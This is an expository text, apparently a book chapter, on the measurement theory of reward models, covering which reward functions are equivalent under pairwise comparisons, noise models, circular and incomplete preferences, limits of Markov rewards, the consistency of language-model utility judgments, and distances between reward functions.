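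Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 2 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 0.5 and −0.5. If we add 3 to both poems' scores, the model still predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response in each pair 73% of the time. But both poems now score higher than either medical answer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a uniqueness class of exactly this kind. Their method trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. They call two reward functions equivalent if

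r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and f is any function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions give the same comparison probabilities. They also have the same optimal policy when training rewards high scores but penalises the model for departing from a reference model. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ),

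where π_ref is the reference model and λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt. The factor cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues use this to choose a canonical form. Under mild assumptions, every class contains exactly one reward function that equals λ ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for some language model π. Suppose there are two possible responses, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model, and λ is 1. Scores of 1.10 and 0 give an optimal policy with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The canonical rewards are ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, which still differ by 1.10. No other member of the class has this form, because adding a constant to both rewards would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add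 up to 1.

The free constants are harmless here because the model never has to choose between responses to different prompts. Developers do compare responses across prompts when they use a reward model to filter a large training dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

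The original scores therefore contained useful information about how responses to different prompts compare. The largest loss was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, which don't determine the constants.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, considers reward models whose scores are weighted sums of features. Prompt length is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels out and its weight could be anything. Accuracy can differ between responses to the same prompt, so comparisons can determine its weight. Other things being equal, the model will then also score an accurate answer to one prompt above an inaccurate answer to another. That ranking relies on the assumption that accuracy has the same weight for every prompt, and comparisons within prompts can't test whether the model ranks answers to different prompts correctly.

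Further data can determine the constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings, and required some of them to match the average rating for each prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without this requirement correctly ranked 76.1% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 75.3% for the models trained with it. But the responses they selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower on average.

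Another option is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which joins the separate pieces. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found that such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. They argue that annotators make fewer mistakes on these comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. However, they tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses to one prompt, where the constants cancel. They also simulated the annotators with an existing reward model, which can compare any two responses, whereas a person may have no settled view on whether a good poem is better than a fair medical answer.

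### Where the unit comes from

Within a single prompt, the type of scale depends on what we know about the noise in people's choices.

| Comparisons of single responses | Changes to the scores that fit equally well | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Any strictly increasing change | Ordinal |
| Noise follows a known curve | Adding a constant | Difference |
| Noise follows an unknown curve, with many varied responses | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Interval |

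If people always choose the better response, their choices determine only the order of the responses, not the distances between their scores. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data doesn't recover those distances. When everyone chooses A over B, a larger gap between the scores of A and B always fits better, so the gap has no finite estimate.

If people sometimes choose the worse response, and do so more often when the two responses are close in reward, the frequency of these choices shows how large the reward gap is. The randomness in their choices also sets the unit of reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time.

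We can infer gaps from frequencies only if we know the curve that connects them. Sun and colleagues explain the usual choice, the logistic curve, by assuming that each annotator sees a response's true score plus a personal error. The logistic curve follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. If the errors are normally distributed, we get a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

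Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. Under logistic noise, these odds multiply, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%. Under normal noise, 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations. The gap between A and C is twice that, 1.349, so the model predicts about 91%.

The two predictions are hard to tell apart. Even if we knew both 75% figures exactly, we would need nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C for the difference between the predictions to be twice the standard error. Sun and colleagues point out that in typical training data, each response appears in only one comparison. The disagreement grows along longer chains. With four links, each a 75% preference, people would choose the worse of the two responses at the ends of the chain once in 82 comparisons under logistic noise, but only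 once in about 290 under normal noise.

We don't need to know the curve if we assume that the same increasing curve applies to every pair. If people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, then B lies halfway between A and C whatever the curve is. More generally, the frequencies rank the gaps by size. Suppes and Zinnes call choices that fit this description a monotone system. As with direct questions about strength of preference, this ranking gives an interval scale if there are enough responses.

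The assumption implies that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Fang, Han and colleagues report that statistical tests for this pattern exist, and that some researchers doubt that it always holds.

### Large differences or careful choices?

To know the curve that relates score differences to choice probabilities, we must know its width as well as its shape. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a over b are [r(a) − r(b)]/τ, where the *temperature* τ is higher for people who choose less consistently. Doubling both the scores and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore form a difference scale if we fix τ and an interval scale if we leave it free. Suppes and Zinnes thought that adding such a parameter required strong psychological reasons,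 because the model fits the data equally well without it.

Including a temperature makes sense here because some people choose more carefully than others. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer from a user's choices how much weight she gives to several qualities of a response. Weights of 2 and 1 with a temperature of 1 predict the same choices as weights of 4 and 2 with a temperature of 2. Shen and colleagues therefore require the weights to add up to 1, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 with a temperature of 1/3. The user's choices determine the ratio between the weights but not their total, which is set by convention. If her choices later become more consistent, we can't tell from the choices alone whether she cares more about these qualities or is paying more attention.

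Some prompts may also be harder to judge than others. If each has its own unknown temperature, then each has its own unit as well as its own zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows when information about the strength of preferences can fix the unit. Its model scores a comparison as

[r(a) − r(b) − m]/q,

where q is the unknown scale for the prompt and m is a known margin, which depends on how strongly the annotator said she preferred a. Without margins, we could multiply q and all the reward differences by the same number.

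Suppose the margin is 1 for each pair among A, B and C, and the comparison scores are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C. The reward gaps are then 0.5q + 1, 0.5q + 1 and 1.5q + 1. The first two must add up to the third, so q + 2 = 1.5q + 1, which gives q = 2 and gaps of 2, 2 and 4. If the margins had been 1, 1 and 2, they would have added up as the gaps do, and we couldn't have used this equation to find q. The theorem therefore requires margins that don't add up this way. It doesn't apply to prompts with only one pair of responses, and most prompts in the paper's training data had only one. It also assumes that we know the comparison scores, but in practice we have to estimate them from choices.

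### When the noise varies between responses

Thurstone's model can also give each response its own amount of noise. People might agree that one answer is fairly good but be divided about another, which some love and others hate. Each response then has an average score r and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing a over b is

Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that we can add a constant to every average, or multiply all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number, without changing any probability. The absolute amount of disagreement about a response is therefore not meaningful.

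With only a few responses, even the ratios of gaps can change. Suppes and Zinnes give an example with three.

| Response | Average | Variance | Alternative average | Alternative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13/72 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 203/72 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 6 | 437/72 |

Both versions give the same three comparison probabilities. For example, the gap between A and C divided by the combined standard deviation is 4/√4 = 2 in the first version and 5/√6.25 = 2 in the second. But the gap between B and C is three times the gap between A and B in the first version and four times in the second, so the averages do not form even an interval scale. Three probabilities are too few to determine three averages and three variances. More responses would supply more equations, but Suppes and Zinnes knew of no exact uniqueness theorem for this model.

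Fang and colleagues solve the problem by asking about single responses as well as pairs. They set two thresholds, such as "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1, and record how often a response exceeds each. Suppose a response is acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time. The 50% means its average score is 1, and the 84% means that average is one standard deviation above 0, so the standard deviation is also 1. If another response is acceptable 69% of the time and good 50% of the time, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The thresholds provide the zero and the unit that comparisons lack. In their experiments, however, the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the new scale can be no more accurate than those labels.

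*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers noise that varies from one pair to the next. In its model, the log-odds of choosing a over b are

β(a, b) · [v(a) − v(b)] + η(a, b),

where v is the value a person would arrive at by thinking carefully, β is how much attention she gives to the pair, and η is a default towards one of the two. Suppose she chooses A over B 75% of the time, so that the log-odds are 1.10. A may be better by 1.10 and have her normal attention, or better by only 0.11 and have ten times as much. B may even be better by 1, if she has a default of 2.10 towards A because it is longer or comes first.

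If we know there are no defaults but attention can vary freely, the comparisons give only an ordinal scale. If defaults can vary too, any values fit the data. The paper concludes that larger reward models and more comparisons of the same kind can't solve this problem. We need an assumption or a different kind of evidence, as we do with an agent that might be maximising or minimising its reward.

### Comparing whole courses of events

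When an agent acts over many steps, people can compare whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues worked out what such comparisons determine, assuming unlimited data. In their noisy case, the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another equal the difference between the two trajectories' returns, multiplied by a known number β. They also consider *fragments*, which can start anywhere and have any length. The table leaves out the rewards of transitions that can't occur or that the agent can't reach, because those rewards can take any value.

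| What people compare | Noisy choices, known logistic curve | Perfect choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Determine the reward exactly | Determine it up to positive scaling in some environments, but give little more than the order of rewards in others |
| Complete trajectories from a start state | Determine it up to shaping with the same potential at all start states | Leave at least that shaping and positive scaling undetermined |

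Noisy comparisons of fragments determine so much because one fragment can be a single step and the other empty. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of choosing the step are β times its reward. This fixes the reward's zero point as well as its unit. In practice, we would have to ask someone whether she would rather have one step happen or nothing at all, which is often a strange question.

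Complete trajectories don't allow this comparison, so comparing them determines returns only up to a common constant. Adding a constant to every return amounts to shaping.

If people always choose the fragment with the higher total reward, how much their choices reveal about the rewards depends on the environment. If every episode ends after one step, their choices reveal only the order of the rewards and which are above or below 0. When fragments are longer, people compare sums of rewards, and enough of these comparisons can determine the rewards up to a choice of unit.

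A judge who makes mistakes can tell us more about the returns than one who never does. The assistant from earlier has returns of 0 for declining a question, 1 for answering at once and 1.5 for looking the matter up. A perfect judge always chooses looking up over answering, and answering over declining. She would do the same if looking up had a return of 100. A noisy judge with β = 1 chooses looking up over answering 62% of the time, and answering over declining 73% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 0.5 and 1, which equal the gaps between the returns.

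We need these gaps when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a search has only a 60% chance of working, and the assistant has to decline if it fails. Searching is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the assistant should answer at once. If a successful search had a return of 100, searching would be worth 60, so it should search. Skalse and colleagues note that most of the data sources they study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that perfect comparisons are not sufficient when outcomes depend on chance.

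The extra information is only as reliable as the noise model. Suppose the noisy judge pays little attention when comparing answering with declining, so she chooses answering only 55% of the time. If we don't know this, we infer a gap of 0.2 instead of 1, and returns of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Searching now appears to be worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, more than the 0.2 for answering at once, so the assistant makes the wrong choice. The inferred order is still correct, because she chose the better option in each pair more than half the time.

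### Aiming only for the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that we often don't need the gaps between rewards. If we use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will give the same choice. They call the weaker aim of getting the order right *order consistency*. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is one way to achieve it, but this also requires predicting how often people will choose each response, which may be harder.

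Their alternative labels each response as a winner or a loser, ignoring which response it was compared with, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The score is the classifier's log-odds that the response wins. Within a prompt, better responses should win more often. But the score also depends on the quality of the competing responses, so a mediocre response to a prompt with mostly bad responses can score higher than a good response to a prompt with mostly excellent ones. The method therefore gives us no more reason than before to compare scores across prompts.

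Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. The classifiers generally picked better responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators' errors followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a mismatched curve can't explain its weaker results. A correct model of the noise may help little when comparisons are few and unreliable.

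Order consistency is enough for picking the best response when we know what each response will be, but not for averaging scores, which we need to do when an action has uncertain results. It may also be too weak for training a language model with a penalty, where the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the resulting probabilities.

### Adding evidence about strength

If we do need the gaps, we can collect evidence about how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses clues such as how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators agreed. People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are generally faster than others. *ResponseRank* therefore sorts the comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator, and uses the clue only to rank comparisons by preference strength within each group.

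Suppose an annotator made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The method trains the reward model to give the first pair the largest reward gap and the third the smallest, such as gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5. It also adds a dummy entry with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the model to score each chosen response above the rejected one. The probability of a ranking is the probability of drawing its entries in order, where each draw picks from the remaining entries with probability proportional to e^gap. If a group has only one comparison, the probability that it ranks above the dummy entry is e^gap/(e^gap + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

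These are comparisons of preference differences, so in theory enough of them give an interval scale. To measure how well a model has learned the gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues take random pairs of items and correlate the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. This correlation is meaningful on an interval scale, but it doesn't reflect which item in each pair is better, so we need to check accuracy separately.

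In simulations with known utilities, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons between language model responses, each judged by four annotators. Using agreement between the annotators as the clue raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. The method also matched the Bradley–Terry model's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

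Agreement roughly estimates how often people choose one response over the other, so ranking comparisons by agreement uses the same information as a monotone system. We can do this without knowing the exact curve that connects agreement to strength, but we have to assume that disagreement means a weak preference. That assumption may be wrong, since four people with strong but conflicting preferences would also disagree.

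Other clues worked less well. Using annotators' statements of whether their preference was slight or clear gave an improvement of only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. Response times gave poor results, even though they had worked in the simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times included much more than the time spent choosing, because the MultiPref annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities of the responses.

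## What if no single scale represents the preferences?

Preferences may have no representation because they are cyclic, because they leave some options unranked, or because they concern a whole pattern of behaviour while the reward function scores only single steps. The uniqueness class is then empty, but software will still fit numbers to the preferences, and the results look just like a real scale.

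### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75% of the time. The log-odds of each choice are 1.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so around the loop they should add up to

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

They add up to 3.30, so no scores fit exactly. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

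*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that this test is complete. If comparisons link all the responses, scores that fit exactly exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. To construct them, we set one response's score to 0 and find each other response's score by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first. Any two such chains form a loop, so they give the same score. The scores again form a difference scale.

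Preferences can fail to fit a single scale even if most people choose the better response in every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who thinks carefully, but annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others. C's mistake might be obvious next to B, which covers the same point, and easy to miss next to A, which is organised differently. If the log-odds of choosing the better response equal the difference in worth multiplied by the attention, the log-odds for A over B and B over C need not add up to those for A over C, as a single scale requires.

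| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | How often people choose the first | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first, although A is better and wins both its comparisons.

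This happens because the fit matches each response's total win rate. B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, a total of 1.28, while A's total is only 1.20. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that scores always follow the order of the model's total win probabilities when the curve relating score gaps to choices is strictly increasing. B's easy win over C therefore outweighs its loss to A. The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If there were twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the same pairwise win rates would put A first.

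When preferences are weak, fitting the model is approximately a least-squares problem. The fit splits the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a part that circulates around loops, and discards the second. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the same split but estimates both parts.

Scores can pass the test without measuring what people would value on reflection. Suppose annotators like familiar formats, so every response in a familiar format gets the same fixed increase in its score. The log-odds still add up to zero around every loop, and the model fits perfectly, but a worse response can rank first because its format is familiar.

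Inattention increases the number of comparisons needed even when it does not distort the ranking. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1, and we want at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a lower bound of 4 comparisons if attention is 1 and 325 if it is 0.1. The number needed grows with the inverse square of attention.

The same paper looks for circular preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge which of two language models gave the better answer. The analysis excludes ties and rarely compared pairs, which leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular part accounts for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it produced a share as large as 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations. Predictions from the best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information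 per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. For scale, a fair coin toss carries one bit.

The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer probably takes more attention. But pooling votes from different people can also create circular preferences, even when each person is consistent. If three people rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The votes are therefore good evidence that no single score fits the pooled preferences, but much weaker evidence that inattention is why.

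### Preferences with gaps

An agent that can't rank two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them. We can tell the difference by slightly improving one option. If the agent was indifferent, it will now prefer the improved option, but if it had no ranking, it may still have none.

Suppose an assistant can give a student frank feedback on an essay, gentle feedback, or no feedback. The assistant cares about accuracy and kindness, and considers one option at least as good as another only if the first is at least as good on both.

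| Feedback | Accuracy, u₁ | Kindness, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 4 | 1 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The assistant prefers either frank or gentle feedback to none, but does not rank the two against each other. This would remain true if the gentle feedback improved to 1.5 and 3.5.

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. For complete preferences, a single function is enough.

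A single function can also preserve every ranking held by an agent with incomplete preferences, as Robert Aumann showed in 1962, but it adds rankings the agent doesn't have. Here, u₁ + u₂ ranks frank above gentle and u₁ + 3u₂ ranks gentle above frank, but the assistant holds neither ranking.

More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) gives the rule for when two sets do so, for finitely many outcomes. Each set generates a collection containing every function we can build by multiplying members of the set by non-negative numbers, adding them together and adding constants, along with the limits of such functions. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection.

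In the example, we can replace u₂ with 10u₂ + 5, or add u₁ + u₂ to the set, without changing any preference. Accuracy and kindness each have an interval scale, but their units are unrelated, so we can't meaningfully say that frank beats gentle on accuracy by more than gentle beats frank on kindness. The gaps are 3 and 2, but multiplying u₂ by 10 makes them 3 and 20. Averaging the two utilities has the same problem, because frank wins 2.5 to 2, but gentle wins 3.5 to 3 if we double u₂ first.

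Some numbers stay the same under all these changes. A gamble that gives frank feedback with probability p and otherwise no feedback has expected utilities of 4p and p, so gentle feedback is at least as good whenever p is 25% or less. Above 25%, the assistant doesn't rank the two options. An agent with complete preferences would be indifferent at a single probability, or would prefer the same option at every probability.

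Danan and colleagues point out that an apparent gap in an agent's preferences may be a gap in our knowledge of them. If several utility functions fit everything we know about an agent, we can be sure that it prefers one gamble to another only when all of the functions agree. A set of functions can therefore describe an agent that ranks every pair of gambles but that we have not observed enough. More data would shrink the set in that case, but not if the agent itself has no ranking for some pairs.

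### Goals that step-by-step rewards cannot express

So far we have started from a reward function and asked which others are equivalent to it, but some goals do not correspond to any reward function. Suppose an assistant writes a document in two parts and can use British or American spelling in each. The goal is consistency, so both consistent documents should score higher than both mixed ones. Let the rewards for British and American spelling be b₁ and a₁ in the first part and b₂ and a₂ in the second, after any discounting.

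The consistent documents have returns of b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂, and the mixed ones have returns of b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. Each pair adds up to b₁ + a₁ + b₂ + a₂, so the consistent documents can't both have higher returns than the mixed ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. It studies *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule for which policies can be optimal together. Each state must have a list of acceptable actions, and the optimal policies must be exactly those that choose only from these lists. So if moving left everywhere and moving up everywhere are both optimal, any mixture of left and up is optimal too. The rule also means that no Markov reward can make "play rock,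 paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy.

These limits do not apply when the goal is to follow one particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that we can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. The difficulty arises when we want to accept several policies or rank them.

Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward function could make exactly the acceptable policies optimal for some of these sets. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Even when each of several environments has a suitable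 reward function, there may be no single function that works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a scalar reward is enough. Their agent has preferences over gambles on finite histories, including histories that stop early. These must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the utility gap between them by γ(t). The five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward function r with

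u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is any history and the empty history has a utility of 0.

The preferences determine the discount γ(t), which can vary from step to step. They also determine the reward r up to multiplication by a positive number, so r is on a ratio scale. As with noisy comparisons of fragments, adding potential shaping would change the preferences, because the agent also compares a single step with nothing at all.

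The goal of consistent spelling violates the fifth axiom. The agent prefers the second part to use whichever spelling, British or American, the first part used. But multiplying a gap by γ(t) cannot change its sign, so the same spelling would have to be at least as good after either first part. We can fix this by including the first part's spelling in the state, so that the reward for the second part can depend on it.

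A limit on average harm violates independence. An example is the requirement that an assistant help with as many requests as possible while leaking private data in at most 1% of cases.

| Behaviour | Requests helped | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 2% |
| Careful | 50% | 0% |
| Half bold, half refusing everything | 45% | 1% |
| Half careful, half refusing everything | 25% | 0% |

Careful is better than bold, because bold breaks the limit. But if we mix each equally with refusing everything, the bold mixture is within the limit and helps more. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and show that such goals can also violate continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who uses a scalar reward accepts these restrictions, including the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared.

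### Do language models' judgments fit one dollar scale?

Some AI systems ask a language model how much a user would pay for various options, fit a utility function to the answers and choose on the user's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one utility function can reproduce the answers.

They asked for the most a user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay $400 for a flight priced at $360, and $300 for one priced at $220. The flights are then worth $40 and $80 more than they cost, so the second would have to cost $40 more to make the user indifferent between them. If the model answers $100 when asked for that price change directly, no single utility function fits all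 three answers.

This scale is absolute, like counting, because its unit is the dollar and its zero is buying nothing. The questions about pairs of offers would by themselves give only a difference scale, which has no fixed zero. The answers to those questions must also pass the cycle test, with dollars in place of log-odds.

The test covered 43 flights, apartments and hotel rooms and nine short descriptions of a user's preferences, such as wanting a low fare above all. Each of six models answered all 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues gave every item its own utility, without assuming how that utility depended on features such as travel time. They assumed only that an offer's value is the item's utility minus its price.

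The table gives the typical error left after fitting the best utilities, as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns compare answers about pairs of offers with answers about single items, in 48 cases for each model.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers differ significantly | Answers favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
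| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

For five of the models, the test rejected a single utility function for each of the nine user descriptions. For Qwen, it did so for four of the nine. Qwen's errors were not small, so its answers may have varied too much for the test to reject one for more descriptions.

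The difference between hotels and the rest is partly a result of the design. For each description, the hotel fit had only three utilities to explain 23 answers, while the flight fit had 19 utilities to explain 38 answers, so it could accommodate more inconsistent answers.

Ford and colleagues also broke some comparisons into smaller steps and added up the answers. For GPT-OSS, the total differed from the direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen. All six models did worse with sixteen steps than with two, although this check used only four sequences of offers.

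What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked, and the study had no human participants, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. Even a consistent model could misjudge a user.

### When is an approximate scale good enough?

Tukey pointed out that an instrument with small errors is still useful, and the same may be true of a single scale that represents preferences imperfectly. This seems largely right for the Chatbot Arena votes, since one score per model predicts them almost as well as anything could.

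A poor fit undermines a conclusion only if the errors are large enough to overturn it. Claude Opus's typical error for flights was $17. If its fitted utilities favour one flight by $100, the preference is probably not an artefact of the fit, but a $10 advantage could easily be. For hotels, where the typical error was $109, even a $100 advantage is weak evidence of a preference. Claims about ratios of gaps are even easier to overturn. In the three-response example, A's true lead over B equals B's lead over C, but the fitted leads are −0.12 and 1.11.

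Scores can have a small average error and still rank the wrong option first. If we divide all the log-odds in that example by five, people choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 52%. The best-fitting scores now lose only about 0.003 bits per comparison, about the same as for the Chatbot Arena votes, but they still rank B above A even though most people choose A over B. The circular part is 31% of the squared log-odds here, compared with 4.2% in the votes, so any reversals among the Chatbot Arena models probably affect only those with similar scores. When picking the best option matters, comparing the leading candidates directly is safer than relying on their scores.

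If an agent's preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, a single utility function can still be good enough for making a decision, as long as it respects the rankings the agent does have. But an option's having the highest utility under that function is not evidence that the agent prefers it.

For goals about patterns of behaviour, an approximate reward may be enough for training but not for ranking the alternatives. For example, we can get consistent spelling in a two-part document by giving a reward of 1 for each part in British spelling and 0 for each part in American. The best document is consistently British, with a return of 2. But a mixed document has a return of 1 and a consistently American one has 0, so an assistant that learned imperfectly would earn more reward by mixing the spellings than by using American throughout.

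## How can two reward functions be compared when their numbers are arbitrary?

A learned reward function almost never matches the intended one exactly, so we usually need to know how far apart the two are, not just whether they are equivalent. The obvious measure, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rewards, can be large for equivalent reward functions and small for ones that rank actions in opposite orders. Suppose an agent acts only once and has three possible actions. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (10, 12, 14) are equivalent, because doubling the first set and adding 10 gives the second, but they are 19.1 apart. Rewards of (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01, 0) are only 0.03 apart, but the best action under one is the worst under the other.

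Researchers have usually avoided the problem by training an agent on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why this can mislead. A low score may result from a wrong reward or from failed training, and an agent can score well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

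### Comparing canonical forms

We can compare two reward functions if we first remove everything arbitrary from them. We decide which changes to ignore, replace each reward function with the canonical form of its class, divide that form by its size, and measure the distance between the two results.

In the one-step problem, only the starting state has a potential, so shaping adds the same number to all three rewards. Subtracting the average removes that number, turning (0, 1, 2) into (−1, 0, 1) and (10, 12, 14) into (−2, 0, 2). Dividing each vector by its length gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71) in both cases, so the distance is 0.

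The same steps turn (0, 2, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the canonical form of (0, 1, 2). Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so we halve the distance to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.5. We can also calculate this from the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards. The squared distance is 2 − 2ρ, so half the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Here ρ is 0.5, which also gives 0.5.

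We can judge whether such a number is useful by comparing it with *regret*, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. In the table, the true reward is (0, 1, 2), so an agent could lose at most 2.

| Wrong reward | Correlation | Distance | Regret from its best action | Worst regret from any change it favours or allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12, 14) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
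| (1, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

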